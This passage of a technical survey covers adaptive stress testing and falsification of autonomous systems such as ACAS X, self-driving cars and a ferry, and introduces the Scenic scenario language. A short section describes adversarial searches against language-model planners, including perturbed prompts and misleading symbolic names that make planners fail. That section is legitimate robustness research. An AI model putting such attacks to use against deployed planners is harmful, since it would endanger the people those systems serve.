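A single tool's results can change a lot from year to year. In 2024, ARIsTEO falsified AT51 under the fixed rule in one trial out of ten, after 1,371 simulations. In 2025 and 2026 it succeeded in all ten, after an average of 6.9 and 13.5 simulations. According to the three reports, it used the same type of surrogate and the same main settings each year. A difference between two tools in one year's table may therefore come from set-up details missing from the report.

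### How far the benchmarks are from a driving system

The competition's models are small. The F-16 model, one of the more complex, has 16 continuous variables, and tools search over three starting angles. None of the models includes a camera, whereas a single image given to a driving network can contain over a million numbers. The five-car model has no pedestrians, weather or road markings. A tool's success rate on these models is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on a car that has to recognise what is in front of it.

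The simulations also cover only 10 to 100 seconds each, and they run fast enough for teams to do thousands of them. With the slow LuxSpace satellite model, one trial of 1,500 simulations would take almost three months.

The organisers also chose many of the requirements with falsification in mind. Khandait and colleagues explain in the 2024 report that they set the fuel controller's limits "to make falsification feasible but reasonably hard". They also explain that the five-car requirements are artificial, designed to show how the complexity of a formula affects the search. The success rates therefore don't indicate how often real controllers violate their requirements. An engineer testing a finished product usually doesn't know whether a violation exists.

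## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the most likely failure

It is often obvious that a system sharing its surroundings with other people can fail in some scenario. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driving system to avoid a crash. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore looks for the most probable failure (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018, *Adaptive Stress Testing*).

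### The objective

A simulator for AST advances in steps. At step $t$ it is in state $s_t$, which covers both the system under test and its surroundings, and a disturbance $x_t$ occurs with probability density $p(x_t \mid s_t)$. With $E$ for the set of failure states and $T$ for the step at which the run ends, the task is

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

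In the aircraft studies, $E$ contains every state in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Multiplying the densities is valid only if each disturbance is independent of the earlier ones, given the current state. If a crash requires a position sensor to err to the left 20 times in a row, and each such error has a probability of one in ten, the product is $10^{-20}$. But a bent mounting bracket would cause all 20 errors, and a bent bracket is far more likely than that. The search will rank this crash much too low unless the tester models lasting faults as part of the state.

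Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the most likely failure also gives an upper bound on how likely any other failure can be. This holds for the global maximum, but they warn that the search can get stuck at a local maximum and may then miss more likely failures.

### The three-part reward

AST treats the task as a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Here the actions are the disturbances. The system under test is part of what the program acts on, so the program learns to be its adversary. Lee and colleagues use this reward:

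$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends safely} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

The miss distance $d$ measures how close a safe run came to failing, for example as the smallest distance between two aircraft. It guides the search much as robustness does in falsification. Once a run fails, how severe the failure is doesn't affect the total reward, and only a higher likelihood can improve it.

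A three-step run with two possible paths shows why the bonus $R_E$ must be large. On one path, the pedestrian behaves normally and the car passes 3 metres away. On the other, the pedestrian does something unusual and the car hits them.

| Path | Probability of each step | Product | Sum of logs | Total if $R_E = 0$ | Total if $R_E = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, 3 m away | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | −2.1 | −5.1 | −5.1 |
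| Collision | 0.1, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.0001 | −9.2 | −9.2 | 90.8 |

Without a bonus, the safe path has the higher total, so the program would learn not to interfere with the car. Any bonus above 4.1 gives the collision the higher total. A second collision, with a probability of 0.1 at each of its three steps, has a product of 0.001, ten times that of the first. Its logs sum to −6.9, so with the bonus it has the highest total, 93.1. Among failures, the path with the largest sum of logs always has the largest product of likelihoods, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms and a larger number has a larger logarithm.

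The gap that the bonus has to cover grows with the length of the run. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, give failures a reward of zero and penalise safe runs, which is equivalent to giving failures a bonus. They tested four values for the fixed part of the penalty on a self-driving truck. Raising it from 500 to 10,000 increased the share of runs ending in a collision from 45 to 96 per cent, but lowered the average log-likelihood from about −2,500 to about −5,400. Every sufficiently large penalty has the same best path in theory, but in practice a very large one may obscure the differences in likelihood between failures. The results for the two intermediate values did not follow a steady trend, and with only 300 training episodes per value, some of the variation is probably due to chance.

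Units can also affect the ranking, because $p$ is usually a density. Position noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has a peak density of about 4 per metre, or 0.04 per centimetre. Each extra step with zero noise therefore adds 1.4 to the total log-likelihood if the tester works in metres, but subtracts 3.2 if the tester works in centimetres. The choice of units can therefore decide whether an early crash or a late one counts as more likely.

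Several studies of cars avoid this problem by penalising the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single variable is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A step without any disturbance then adds no penalty. But this penalty can rank a less likely failure above a more likely one. One disturbance of three standard deviations followed by three quiet steps has a total penalty of 3, while four disturbances of one standard deviation each have a total of 4, so the single large disturbance ranks higher. Under the normal distribution that these studies assume, the log-density falls by half the square of the distance, which is 4.5 for the single disturbance and 2 in total for the four small ones. The four small disturbances are therefore about 12 times as likely.

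### Tree search with random seeds

Lee and colleagues received the prototype aircraft warning system as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so they controlled the simulator through random seeds. A seed is a set of integers that determines the output of the simulator's random number generator. At each step, the search supplies a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw the disturbance from $p$, then returns the disturbance's density, the miss distance and whether a failure occurred.

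The same list of seeds always produces the same run, so the list can stand in for the hidden state. To return to an earlier situation, the program resets the simulator and replays the seeds that led there. The algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search in which each node is a list of seeds:

1. Start with an empty tree and no best path.
2. Reset the simulator and begin an empty list of seeds.
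3. If the current list is not yet in the tree, add it as a new node and go to step 7.
4. Otherwise, add one to the node's visit count $N$. If the node has fewer than $kN^{\alpha}$ seeds to choose from, draw a new one at random and add it.
5. Choose the seed $x$ with the highest value of
$$Q(x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N(x)}}$$
where $Q(x)$ is the average total reward after choosing $x$ at this node, and $N(x)$ is how often the program has chosen it.
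6. Run the simulator for one step with that seed, record the reward and add the seed to the list. If the run has ended, go to step 8. Otherwise, return to step 3.
7. Finish the run with random seeds. This part is called a rollout.
8. Update $Q$ and $N(x)$ for every seed chosen inside the tree, using the rewards that followed it.
9. If the run's total reward is the highest so far, store its complete list of seeds. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then output the stored list.

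Step 4 is called progressive widening. There are so many possible seeds that if the program drew a new one each time, it would almost never try the same one twice, and its averages would be unreliable. In the two-aircraft tests, $k$ was 0.5 and $\alpha$ was 0.85. After 2,000 runs, the first node therefore had about 320 seeds, with an average of about six visits each.

The formula in step 5 balances seeds that have done well against seeds with few trials. For example, suppose a node has 100 visits and $c$ is 100, as in the same tests. One seed averages −50 after 40 trials, and another averages −120 after 4. The square-root term adds 34 to the first and 107 to the second, for totals of −16 and −13, so the program tries the second seed again.

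Step 9 is necessary because the best run usually comes from a rollout, and the tree doesn't record the seeds used there. The averages can also hide the best run, since a seed that leads to one likely failure and many harmless runs may have a poor $Q$. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a variant for systems that can be scored only at the end of a run. Midway through each rollout, the program inserts the best action found so far.

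This search is good at combining moderately unlikely events. If a failure takes ten gusts in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, random simulation would need about ten billion runs to find it. If the first gust reduces the miss distance, the tree search can keep it and look for a second. But the search can't make a useful gust slightly stronger, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. A single gust with a probability of one in a million would still take about a million draws to find.

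### Failures that another system avoids

When a new version replaces an old one, engineers want to know which situations only the new version handles badly. They could run both on random situations, but such failures are extremely rare. They could also stress test the new version and replay each failure on the old one, but that search would ignore the old version's behaviour.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, search both at once. They compare ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with its predecessor TCAS. Two copies of the simulator, one for each system, receive the same seed at every step. The final rewards are:

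| | Ends in a failure | Ends safely |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | $+R_E$ | $-d_1$ |
| Baseline | $-R_E$ | $+d_2$ |

At each earlier step, the program also receives the sum of the two log-likelihoods. The tree search works unchanged because the pair of simulators behaves like one larger simulator.

The reward doesn't quite match the stated goal of finding the most likely difference. Once the new system fails and the baseline does not, the program can still raise its total by increasing $d_2$, the baseline's miss distance. If distances are in feet, an encounter in which the baseline aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart scores 400 points more than one in which they pass 600 feet apart. A difference of 400 in log-likelihood is a factor of $e^{400}$ in likelihood. A fixed reward for a safe baseline would avoid this problem.

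A shared seed also does not guarantee identical disturbances. If the two systems give different advice, the aircraft end up in different states. The same seed can then produce different pilot actions in each simulator, so part of the difference in outcome may be due to chance.

### Neural networks as the adversary

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the tree search with a neural network. In their simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk, and the network receives each pedestrian's position and speed relative to the car. It outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the program draws the pedestrians' accelerations and the car's sensor errors. After each batch of runs, training raises the probability of disturbances that earned more reward than expected. Unlike the tree search, the network can adjust a disturbance gradually.

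Koren and colleagues' neural network found likelier collisions than tree search in all three of their scenarios. One reason is that a network can learn to keep the sensor noise near zero, whereas each new seed in the tree search brings new noise. They also report that the network needed less than 1 per cent as many simulator steps. Their figures support this in two scenarios, but in the other the network needed 800,000 steps against 1.85 million, or 43 per cent. They had also multiplied the tree search's average number of steps by 100 to represent the repetitions needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search in that scenario took about 18,500 steps to find a collision.

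The first network needed access to the simulator's state and worked for only one starting situation. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed both limits with a recurrent network. Its inputs are the previous disturbance and the starting situation, and its memory lets it track what has happened without observing the state. The starting situation consists of five numbers, such as the car's speed and its distance from the crosswalk. If each number were divided into ten intervals, training a separate network for every combination, as the earlier design required, would take 100,000 networks.

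Recurrent networks are still in use. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) train one to steer several ships towards a vessel with an automatic collision-avoidance system. Their simulator joins models from different suppliers, who may hide the internal workings to protect trade secrets. The network therefore receives only part of the state and relies on memory to make up for the rest.

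These solvers depend heavily on the miss distance. A mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, and each one lowers the reward before the solver receives the bonus for finding a failure. Without the miss distance, a solver that has never found a failure may learn to choose only ordinary disturbances. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, removed the miss distance from the crosswalk problem, and the neural network found no collisions. Tree search still found some in runs of 50 steps, but none with the time step halved and the number of steps doubled to 100.

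Go-Explore, an algorithm developed for difficult video games, succeeded in both cases. It keeps a pool of partial runs, grouped by step number and by the approximate value of the latest disturbance. It picks a run, favouring those with high estimated value and few previous visits, then replays it and continues with random disturbances. This explores well but doesn't refine what it finds. On the 50-step problem, tree search found more probable collisions than Go-Explore did.

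### Expensive simulators and the backward algorithm

Training a network can take tens of thousands of simulator steps, which is too many for a simulator that renders camera images or runs a complete driving system. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first find a failure in a cheap simulator and then adapt it to the expensive one with the backward algorithm:

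1. Replay the disturbances from the cheap failure in the expensive simulator and record the states along the way. The result need not be a crash.
2. Start training near the end of this recording, ten steps before the last one in their experiments. A crash is only a few steps away, so random variation has a reasonable chance of causing one.
3. When a batch of runs contains a failure, move the starting point back by four steps and continue training. The network already knows how to cause a crash from the later point.
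4. If a fixed amount of training brings no failure, move back anyway. After five such moves in a row, discard the cheap failure as an artefact of the cheap simulator.
5. Stop when the network can cause a failure from the beginning of the run.

Most training starts late in the recording, so the runs are short and false leads often become apparent early. This saves simulation steps, but much of the saving is lost if the simulator cannot restart from a stored state and must replay every run from the beginning.

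The table gives the number of simulator steps needed to find a collision at the crosswalk. "Direct" means training only in the slow simulator. In the last column, training starts from the network trained in the fast simulator.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, direct | Expensive steps, backward, new network | Expensive steps, backward, reused network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
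| Steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter on the car's measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No simulated laser sensor | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

The total number of steps is lower than in the direct search only in the first and last rows. In the other two tests, the method saves time only if the low-fidelity simulator runs much faster than the high-fidelity one. The high-fidelity simulator in all four tests was a fairly simple program. Koren and colleagues also tried NVIDIA's DriveSim, a detailed industrial simulator, and found a failure after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. The driver model in that test was still simple.

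Reusing the trained network is riskier than the table suggests. Koren and colleagues mention several other cases in which the reused network never found a failure but a new one did. They suspect the reused network had settled on a narrow range of disturbances and no longer explored enough, so they recommend trying it first and training a new one if that finds no failure.

As with a surrogate model, the search may miss a failure that has no counterpart in the low-fidelity simulator, such as a crash caused by how laser beams reflect off a wet road. Koren and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to find a likely, instructive failure, not estimate how often the car fails.

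### Crashes that are nobody's fault, or always the same

The most likely collision may not help engineers improve the car. In two of the three crosswalk scenarios, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues blame the pedestrian, who turns and walks towards the car. The reward counts every collision, so it does not steer the search away from these. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, add that AST tends to find the same type of failure repeatedly, and change the reward to address both problems.

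The study assigns blame using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules that defines safe distances and the proper response when a gap becomes too small. The settings assume no reaction time and braking at 0.7 times gravity, so a car at 25 mph needs about 9 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. If an obstacle in its path is closer than that and the car brakes less hard than the assumed rate, it is behaving improperly. A collision counts as a failure only if the car behaved improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run. The search is also guided towards failures by the fraction of the run in which the car behaved improperly, instead of by the miss distance.

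The car was blameless in most of the collisions found with the original reward. With the new reward, it behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

A bonus for failures that differ from those already found is meant to make the results more varied. To measure the difference, the program divides each path into the same number of segments, computes the centre of each segment and averages the distances between corresponding centres. The test involved two cars and two pedestrians. A gap that was too small counted as a failure, and the 25 best failures from each search were kept.

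| Type of failure | Original reward | With the variety bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the blame rule, the search still looks for the most likely failure, but within a smaller set of failures. The variety bonus changes the objective, because an unusual failure can outrank a more likely one. Corso and colleagues left combining the two for future work.

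In 2026, Warner and colleagues found that AST still repeated itself, with most of its collisions with the truck following a single pattern. The learned noise also included errors to the right that weren't needed to cause the collision. They compared AST with a diffusion model, a generative network that they repeatedly retrained on the most dangerous noise sequences it had produced. Only 3 per cent of the diffusion model's runs ended in a collision, compared with 95 per cent of AST's. But the diffusion model's average log-likelihood was about −1,500 and AST's was about −2,900, so AST's collisions were far from the most likely ones.

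## What adaptive stress testing found in aircraft, cars and other systems

The most detailed account of AST on a real system concerns ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system, and reported the failures to the developers. ACAS X tracks the surrounding aircraft and, 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, issues an advisory to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. It looks up its advisories in tables that engineers computed in advance, rather than using a neural network.

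### Two aircraft, 100 encounters

Lee and colleagues took 100 starting situations from a statistical model of US air traffic, favouring those likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. Both aircraft carried the prototype. The tree search used 2,000 runs of up to 50 seconds for each starting situation. It controlled how the pilots flew, but only their turns and airspeed while they were following an advisory. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed every advisory perfectly, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

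The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. They fell into a few overlapping types:

- **Crossing in altitude during the delay.** In one encounter, ACAS X told the higher aircraft to climb. Before its pilot reacted, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so it began its climb from below the other one. ACAS X then reversed its advice, but the pilot's next delay made the correction too late.
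- **High turn rates.** A fast turn shortens the time left to react, and ACAS X has to estimate the other aircraft's motion from its distance, bearing and altitude.
- **Manoeuvring against the advisory.** The pilot flies the opposite way during the delay and only then complies. ACAS X resolved most of these cases, and usually only very aggressive manoeuvres ended in a near-collision.
- **Sudden vertical manoeuvres.** Two aircraft are about to pass at different altitudes when one accelerates towards the other.

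Most of the failures had more than one cause. In the first example, the aircraft were also turning towards each other.

Lee and colleagues say that in the other 82 encounters, either no near-collision was reachable from the start or the search missed it. In a second experiment, they gave tree search and plain Monte Carlo simulation (random runs) the same computing time on the same 100-encounter set-up. Monte Carlo found no near-collisions at any time limit, while tree search found them in more encounters as the limit rose. A longer tree search might therefore have reduced the 82.

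The search started from dangerous situations and chose the pilots' worst moves, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate. In about six million randomly simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had about 1.7 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters.

### Three aircraft, and a comparison with TCAS

The search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters in which three aircraft converged on one point, using 1,000 runs per encounter. Some exposed a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair exchanges messages to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In these encounters all three received conflicting messages, so they all got the same instruction and closed in without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and the teams behind both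 systems were working on it. The search found it without any information about the coordination logic, which is good evidence that AST can find faults that matter.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails but TCAS does not. They used 3,000 runs for each of 2,700 starts and kept the ten best paths from each start. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained such a failure, and they came from 10 starts. When the roles were reversed, 39 paths from 22 starts contained a failure of TCAS that ACAS X avoided. It is better to compare the numbers of starts, because paths from the same start may be nearly identical. Both numbers are small, but the result is consistent with large random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17 to 54 per cent, depending on the dataset.

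ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before it alerts, to avoid unnecessary alarms. In some encounters, the earlier advice from TCAS prevented a near-collision that occurred with ACAS X. In one TCAS failure, the first advisories arrived just as the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS reversed its advice, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and they came too close on the third crossing.

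### A car, a flight planner and a ferry

In their crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues tested a simple driving model that travels at 25 mph and brakes for the nearest pedestrian only once that pedestrian is in the road. The table compares tree search with the neural network. A reward closer to zero means the collision needed less unusual behaviour. The step counts for tree search are averages for a single search, whereas Koren and colleagues report multiplied figures.

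| Start | Reward, tree search | Same path without sensor noise | Reward, network | Steps, tree search | Steps, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | −131 | −71 | −62 | 4.9 million | 800,000 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | −38 | −15 | −1.7 | 18,500 | 800,000 |
| Two pedestrians, one on each side | −161 | −104 | −52 | 16.1 million | 1 million |

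Sensor noise accounts for more than half of the network's lead in each row. In the second row, a pedestrian who keeps walking ends up in front of the car, so tree search finds a collision quickly. The engineers also learned from this case that the car should look for people beyond the kerb.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* applies AST to software that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. The software gives a length for each turn, and a run counts as a failure if that length differs by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius. In 5,000 runs per method, AST produced 4,394 failures, the cross-entropy method produced 24, random waypoints produced 5, and routes sampled from a navigation database produced none.

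That total is a poor measure of how many faults the software has, because AST tends to find similar failures repeatedly. Many of the failures involved two identical waypoints in a row. Others, which only AST found, involved waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one, the waypoints were about 486 feet apart and the predicted turn ran some 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel tested an earlier version of the navigation software for milliAmpere 2, a driverless ferry that carried passengers in Trondheim in 2022. The ferry follows a fixed route and avoids other boats only by changing speed. The search steered the other boats and added noise to the ferry's estimates of their positions. In 50,000 runs with fast boats, a search that controlled only the random seeds caused 4,035 collisions,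 and one that set the disturbances directly caused 4,493. The seed version was nearly as effective and requires much less knowledge of the simulator. Some of these collisions might not involve contact, because a collision was counted whenever the ferry entered a zone around another boat that included a safety margin.

### Traffic scenarios and language-model planners

Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, simulated traffic in four accident-prone parts of Hong Kong. Their search controls one car's steering and acceleration, while a standard driver model controls the other cars. The search's score rewards smooth and natural driving as well as collisions. The search caused a collision in 85 per cent of runs, compared with 75.6 per cent without the extra objectives and none when the standard driver model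 also controlled the chosen car. With the extra objectives, the car mostly braked hard instead of making every kind of dangerous manoeuvre, which Li and colleagues consider closer to how real collisions happen. But every collision involves the controlled car, so the 85 per cent mainly measures how easily one badly driven car can cause a crash.

Other recent studies test language models that choose a vehicle's or robot's actions. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (2025), Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues froze a highway simulation at a chosen moment and changed the description the model received. The search could remove a sensor reading, add noise, shuffle the details, delete the worked examples or ask for a different driving style. These options give 240 possible prompts per moment. The researchers sampled five answers to each prompt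 they tried and treated disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty.

Llama 3.2 3B gave more than two different actions on about 60 per cent of the prompts, Dolphin 3.0 8B on about half, and Qwen 3.0 8B on about a quarter. These small models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the figures are poor evidence about current planners.

The benefit of the search itself is also doubtful. Chakraborty and colleagues report that searches limited to 60 prompts characterised the models about as well as searches of the whole space. But the share of prompts with widely varying answers was about the same in both, roughly 45 per cent. The search was supposed to find a higher share, and 60 prompts picked at random should also give about 45 per cent.

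Newer LLM planners also have weaknesses. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests that varied one source of difficulty at a time. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell sharply when a small or moderate part of the map was hidden, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's held up and even improved at intermediate levels. More disturbance does not always bring such a planner closer to failure, which makes a search for failures harder to guide. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes an automatic search for misleading names for the objects and actions in a planning problem. These names made even strong planners fail, although they would not affect a conventional solver.

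### How much depends on the assumed probabilities

AST ranks failures by a probability model that someone has to choose, and a different model can change the ranking. In the flight-planner study, an expert gave the distance between waypoints a normal distribution with a mean of 50 nautical miles and a spread of 30. If the 30 is a standard deviation, about one waypoint in 3,700 lies within 500 feet of the previous one. With a spread of 10, only about one in 80 million would. The tree search draws its waypoints from this distribution, so with the narrower spread it would probably never have found the failures caused by nearly identical waypoints. The absence of failures in the navigation database suggests that such pairs are rare in real flight plans.

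Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average, whatever the car does. The most likely collision they found, with a reward of −1.7, therefore involves a pedestrian walking in front of the car without slowing down. This collision would rank lower in a model where pedestrians look before they cross. But the car would still not respond to people at the kerb, so the proposed fix doesn't depend on the ranking.

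According to Lee and colleagues, sudden vertical manoeuvres are even rarer than the model in the ACAS X study predicts, because the real system warns pilots about nearby traffic before it issues an advisory and the simulator omits those warnings. Leaving out a disturbance altogether is worse than giving it the wrong probability, because no search can then find the failures it causes. The simulator didn't include noisy sensors or pilots who ignore advisories, so the study could not have found near-collisions caused by either.

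The objection therefore casts more doubt on the claim that a failure is the most likely one than on the failure itself. Two of the recent studies avoid the objection by dropping the probability model. Li and colleagues use a score for natural driving instead, and Chakraborty and colleagues assign the same penalty to the loss of any sensor. As a result, neither study can show which failure is most likely.

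### Failures that the system could not have avoided

As at the crosswalk, some failures in the other studies were not the system's fault. Most of the first collisions that Vatle and colleagues found were boats ramming the stationary ferry. They then counted a collision as a failure only if the ferry was moving, but this only partly solved the problem. In one remaining collision, a boat heading west turned south towards the ferry seven seconds before impact. The boat was travelling at 4.6 metres per second, while the ferry can reach only 1.2 and cannot leave its route. It is hard to see what the ferry's software should have done. Vatle and colleagues say that the other boats often behave irrationally.

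Comparing a controller with another one gives better evidence than judging who was to blame. TCAS avoided the near-collision in all 28 ACAS X failures from the differential search, so a different system could prevent them, at least if the pilots' other manoeuvres stayed the same. *Alpha* (2026) similarly compares a language-model planner with a scripted one for a robot that handles objects, running both under the same conditions, including physical faults. In 60 pairs of runs, both planners succeeded in the same 33 and failed in the other 27. The shared failures therefore don't point to a weakness specific to the language model, although a better planner than either might have avoided some of them.

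Even an avoidable failure may not be worth fixing. ACAS X could prevent some of its near-collisions by alerting earlier, as TCAS does, but it would then interrupt pilots more often. In one set of about 293,000 simulated encounters, TCAS issued about 253,000 alerts and ACAS X about 121,000, counting each aircraft's alerts separately.

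## Scenic: describing test environments as probability distributions

Adaptive stress testing needs a probability for everything the environment may do. The ACAS X study took its encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic, but nobody has a ready-made model of every street a camera-driven car might drive on, so the tester has to write one. Fremont and colleagues designed the programming language Scenic for this purpose.

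A Scenic program describes a kind of situation, such as "a badly parked car", and each run of the program produces a different scene of that kind. A scene consists of the positions, orientations and other properties of all objects at one moment. If a tester instead places 12 cars at random, many will face sideways or backwards, and some will overlap. Fixing every position by hand can make the scene realistic, but it gives only a single test, and a car that brakes for a van parked 31 metres ahead may not brake for the same van at 28 metres.

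### A badly parked car, line by line

This program extends an example by Fremont and colleagues with a distance requirement:

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model
ego = Car
place = OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(10, 20) deg
parked = Car left of place by 0.5, facing tilt relative to roadDirection
require (distance to parked) > 20
```

1. The first line loads a driving library, which defines classes such as `Car` and reads the road layout from a map. (A runnable version also needs a line with the map file.)
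2. `ego` is the car from whose viewpoint Scenic builds the scene, usually the one under test. The line gives no position, so Scenic uses the library's defaults: a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic.
3. `place` is a random point on the part of the kerb that `ego` can see. It has a direction as well as a position, and takes its direction from the road.
4. `Uniform(1, -1)` is either 1 or −1, and `Range(10, 20)` is any number from 10 to 20. Their product is an angle of 10 to 20 degrees to either side.
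5. The fifth line puts a second car half a metre to the left of the point, on the road side of the kerb, and turns it by that angle. Without `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure the angle from north.
6. The last line makes Scenic discard any scene in which the parked car is within 20 metres of `ego`.

Scenic also enforces three requirements that don't appear in the program. Every object must lie inside the workspace, no two objects may overlap, and all of them must be visible from `ego`. Visibility extends 50 metres by default, so the parked car is roughly 20 to 50 metres away.

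The phrases that describe a car, such as `left of place by 0.5`, are called specifiers and can be written in any order. The half-metre gap runs from the kerb to the side of the car, so Scenic needs the car's width to work out where its centre goes. If the tester adds `with model BUS`, Scenic chooses the model first, looks up its width and places the centre further from the kerb. To decide which properties to work out first, Scenic builds a graph of how they depend on each other, and it reports an error if the graph contains a cycle. For example, `Car left of (0, 0), facing roadDirection` fails because placing the car to the left of a bare point requires its heading, but looking up the road's direction requires its position.

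### Requirements that hold only some of the time

The distance requirement above is hard, meaning that every scene must meet it. Scenic enforces a soft requirement, such as `require[0.8] (distance to parked) > 20`, with probability 0.8 and otherwise ignores it. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the condition then holds in at least 80 per cent of scenes, but that conclusion depends on when Scenic makes the random choice.

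Suppose a Scenic program enforces a requirement with 80 per cent probability, and the required condition would hold in 10 per cent of scenes without it. If Scenic decides once whether to enforce the requirement and then draws scenes until one passes, 82 per cent of the finished scenes meet the condition. Under the formal definition in the 2019 paper, however, a failed scene invalidates the whole run, including the decision to enforce the requirement. This discards 90 per cent of the runs that enforce the requirement and none of the runs that skip it, so only 36 per cent of the finished scenes meet the condition. A tester who relies on the percentage should measure how often the condition holds in the generated scenes.

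### Behaviour over time

A parked car is a more useful test if it pulls out as the car under test approaches. Scenic describes such actions with behaviours:

```
behavior PullOut():
    while (distance from self to ego) > 15:
        wait
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Pedestrian) < 5:
        take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

The tester attaches this behaviour to the parked car by adding `with behavior PullOut()` to its description. The car waits until `ego` is within 15 metres, then drives along the lane. At every time step, Scenic checks the `interrupt when` condition, and if a pedestrian is within 5 metres, it suspends lane-following and applies full braking for one step. Once the pedestrian is further away, lane-following resumes where it stopped. When a behaviour has several interrupts, later ones take priority over earlier ones, so a tester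 can put collision avoidance above overtaking, and overtaking above ordinary driving.

Behaviours can also sample random values during the simulation, such as a slightly different braking force at each step. Scenic sets only the actions, and the simulator computes how the cars move.

Testers can combine scenarios into larger ones. Two `do` statements on consecutive lines run one scenario after another, and a single `do` with two names runs both at once. `do choose RedLightRunner, Jaywalker, ParkedCar` picks one of the three at random, while `do shuffle` runs all of them in random order. Each scenario can have preconditions, and `choose` picks only from those whose preconditions hold at that moment, so the mixture of tests depends on the map as well as the program. On a road with no shoulder to park on, for example, `RedLightRunner` and `Jaywalker` each have a probability of one half instead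 of one third.

### How Scenic draws a scene

Let $p_0(s)$ be the probability density with which the program's random choices produce scene $s$, and let $R$ be the set of scenes that meet all the hard requirements. The program then defines the distribution

$$p(s) = \frac{p_0(s)\,\mathbf{1}\{s \in R\}}{P_0(R)}$$

where $P_0(R)$ is the probability that a single draw meets the requirements. Scenic samples from this distribution by rejection. It draws a scene, checks the requirements and starts again if any of them fails, which takes $1/P_0(R)$ draws on average. Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred draws, or a few seconds. If no scene can meet the requirements, the process never ends.

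Rejection also changes proportions that the tester may have thought were fixed. Suppose one vehicle in 13 is a bus, and Scenic rejects half of the scenes with a bus because it doesn't fit, but only a tenth of the others. Buses then appear in 4.4 per cent of the finished scenes instead of 7.7 per cent.

To waste fewer draws, Scenic first removes positions that could never meet the requirements. This pruning leaves the final distribution unchanged. It uses four kinds of information:

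- **The size of the object.** The centre of a car can't be right at the edge of the road, so Scenic removes a strip along each side.
- **Relative direction.** If two cars must face each other within 30 metres, Scenic removes stretches of road with no suitable oncoming road within that distance.
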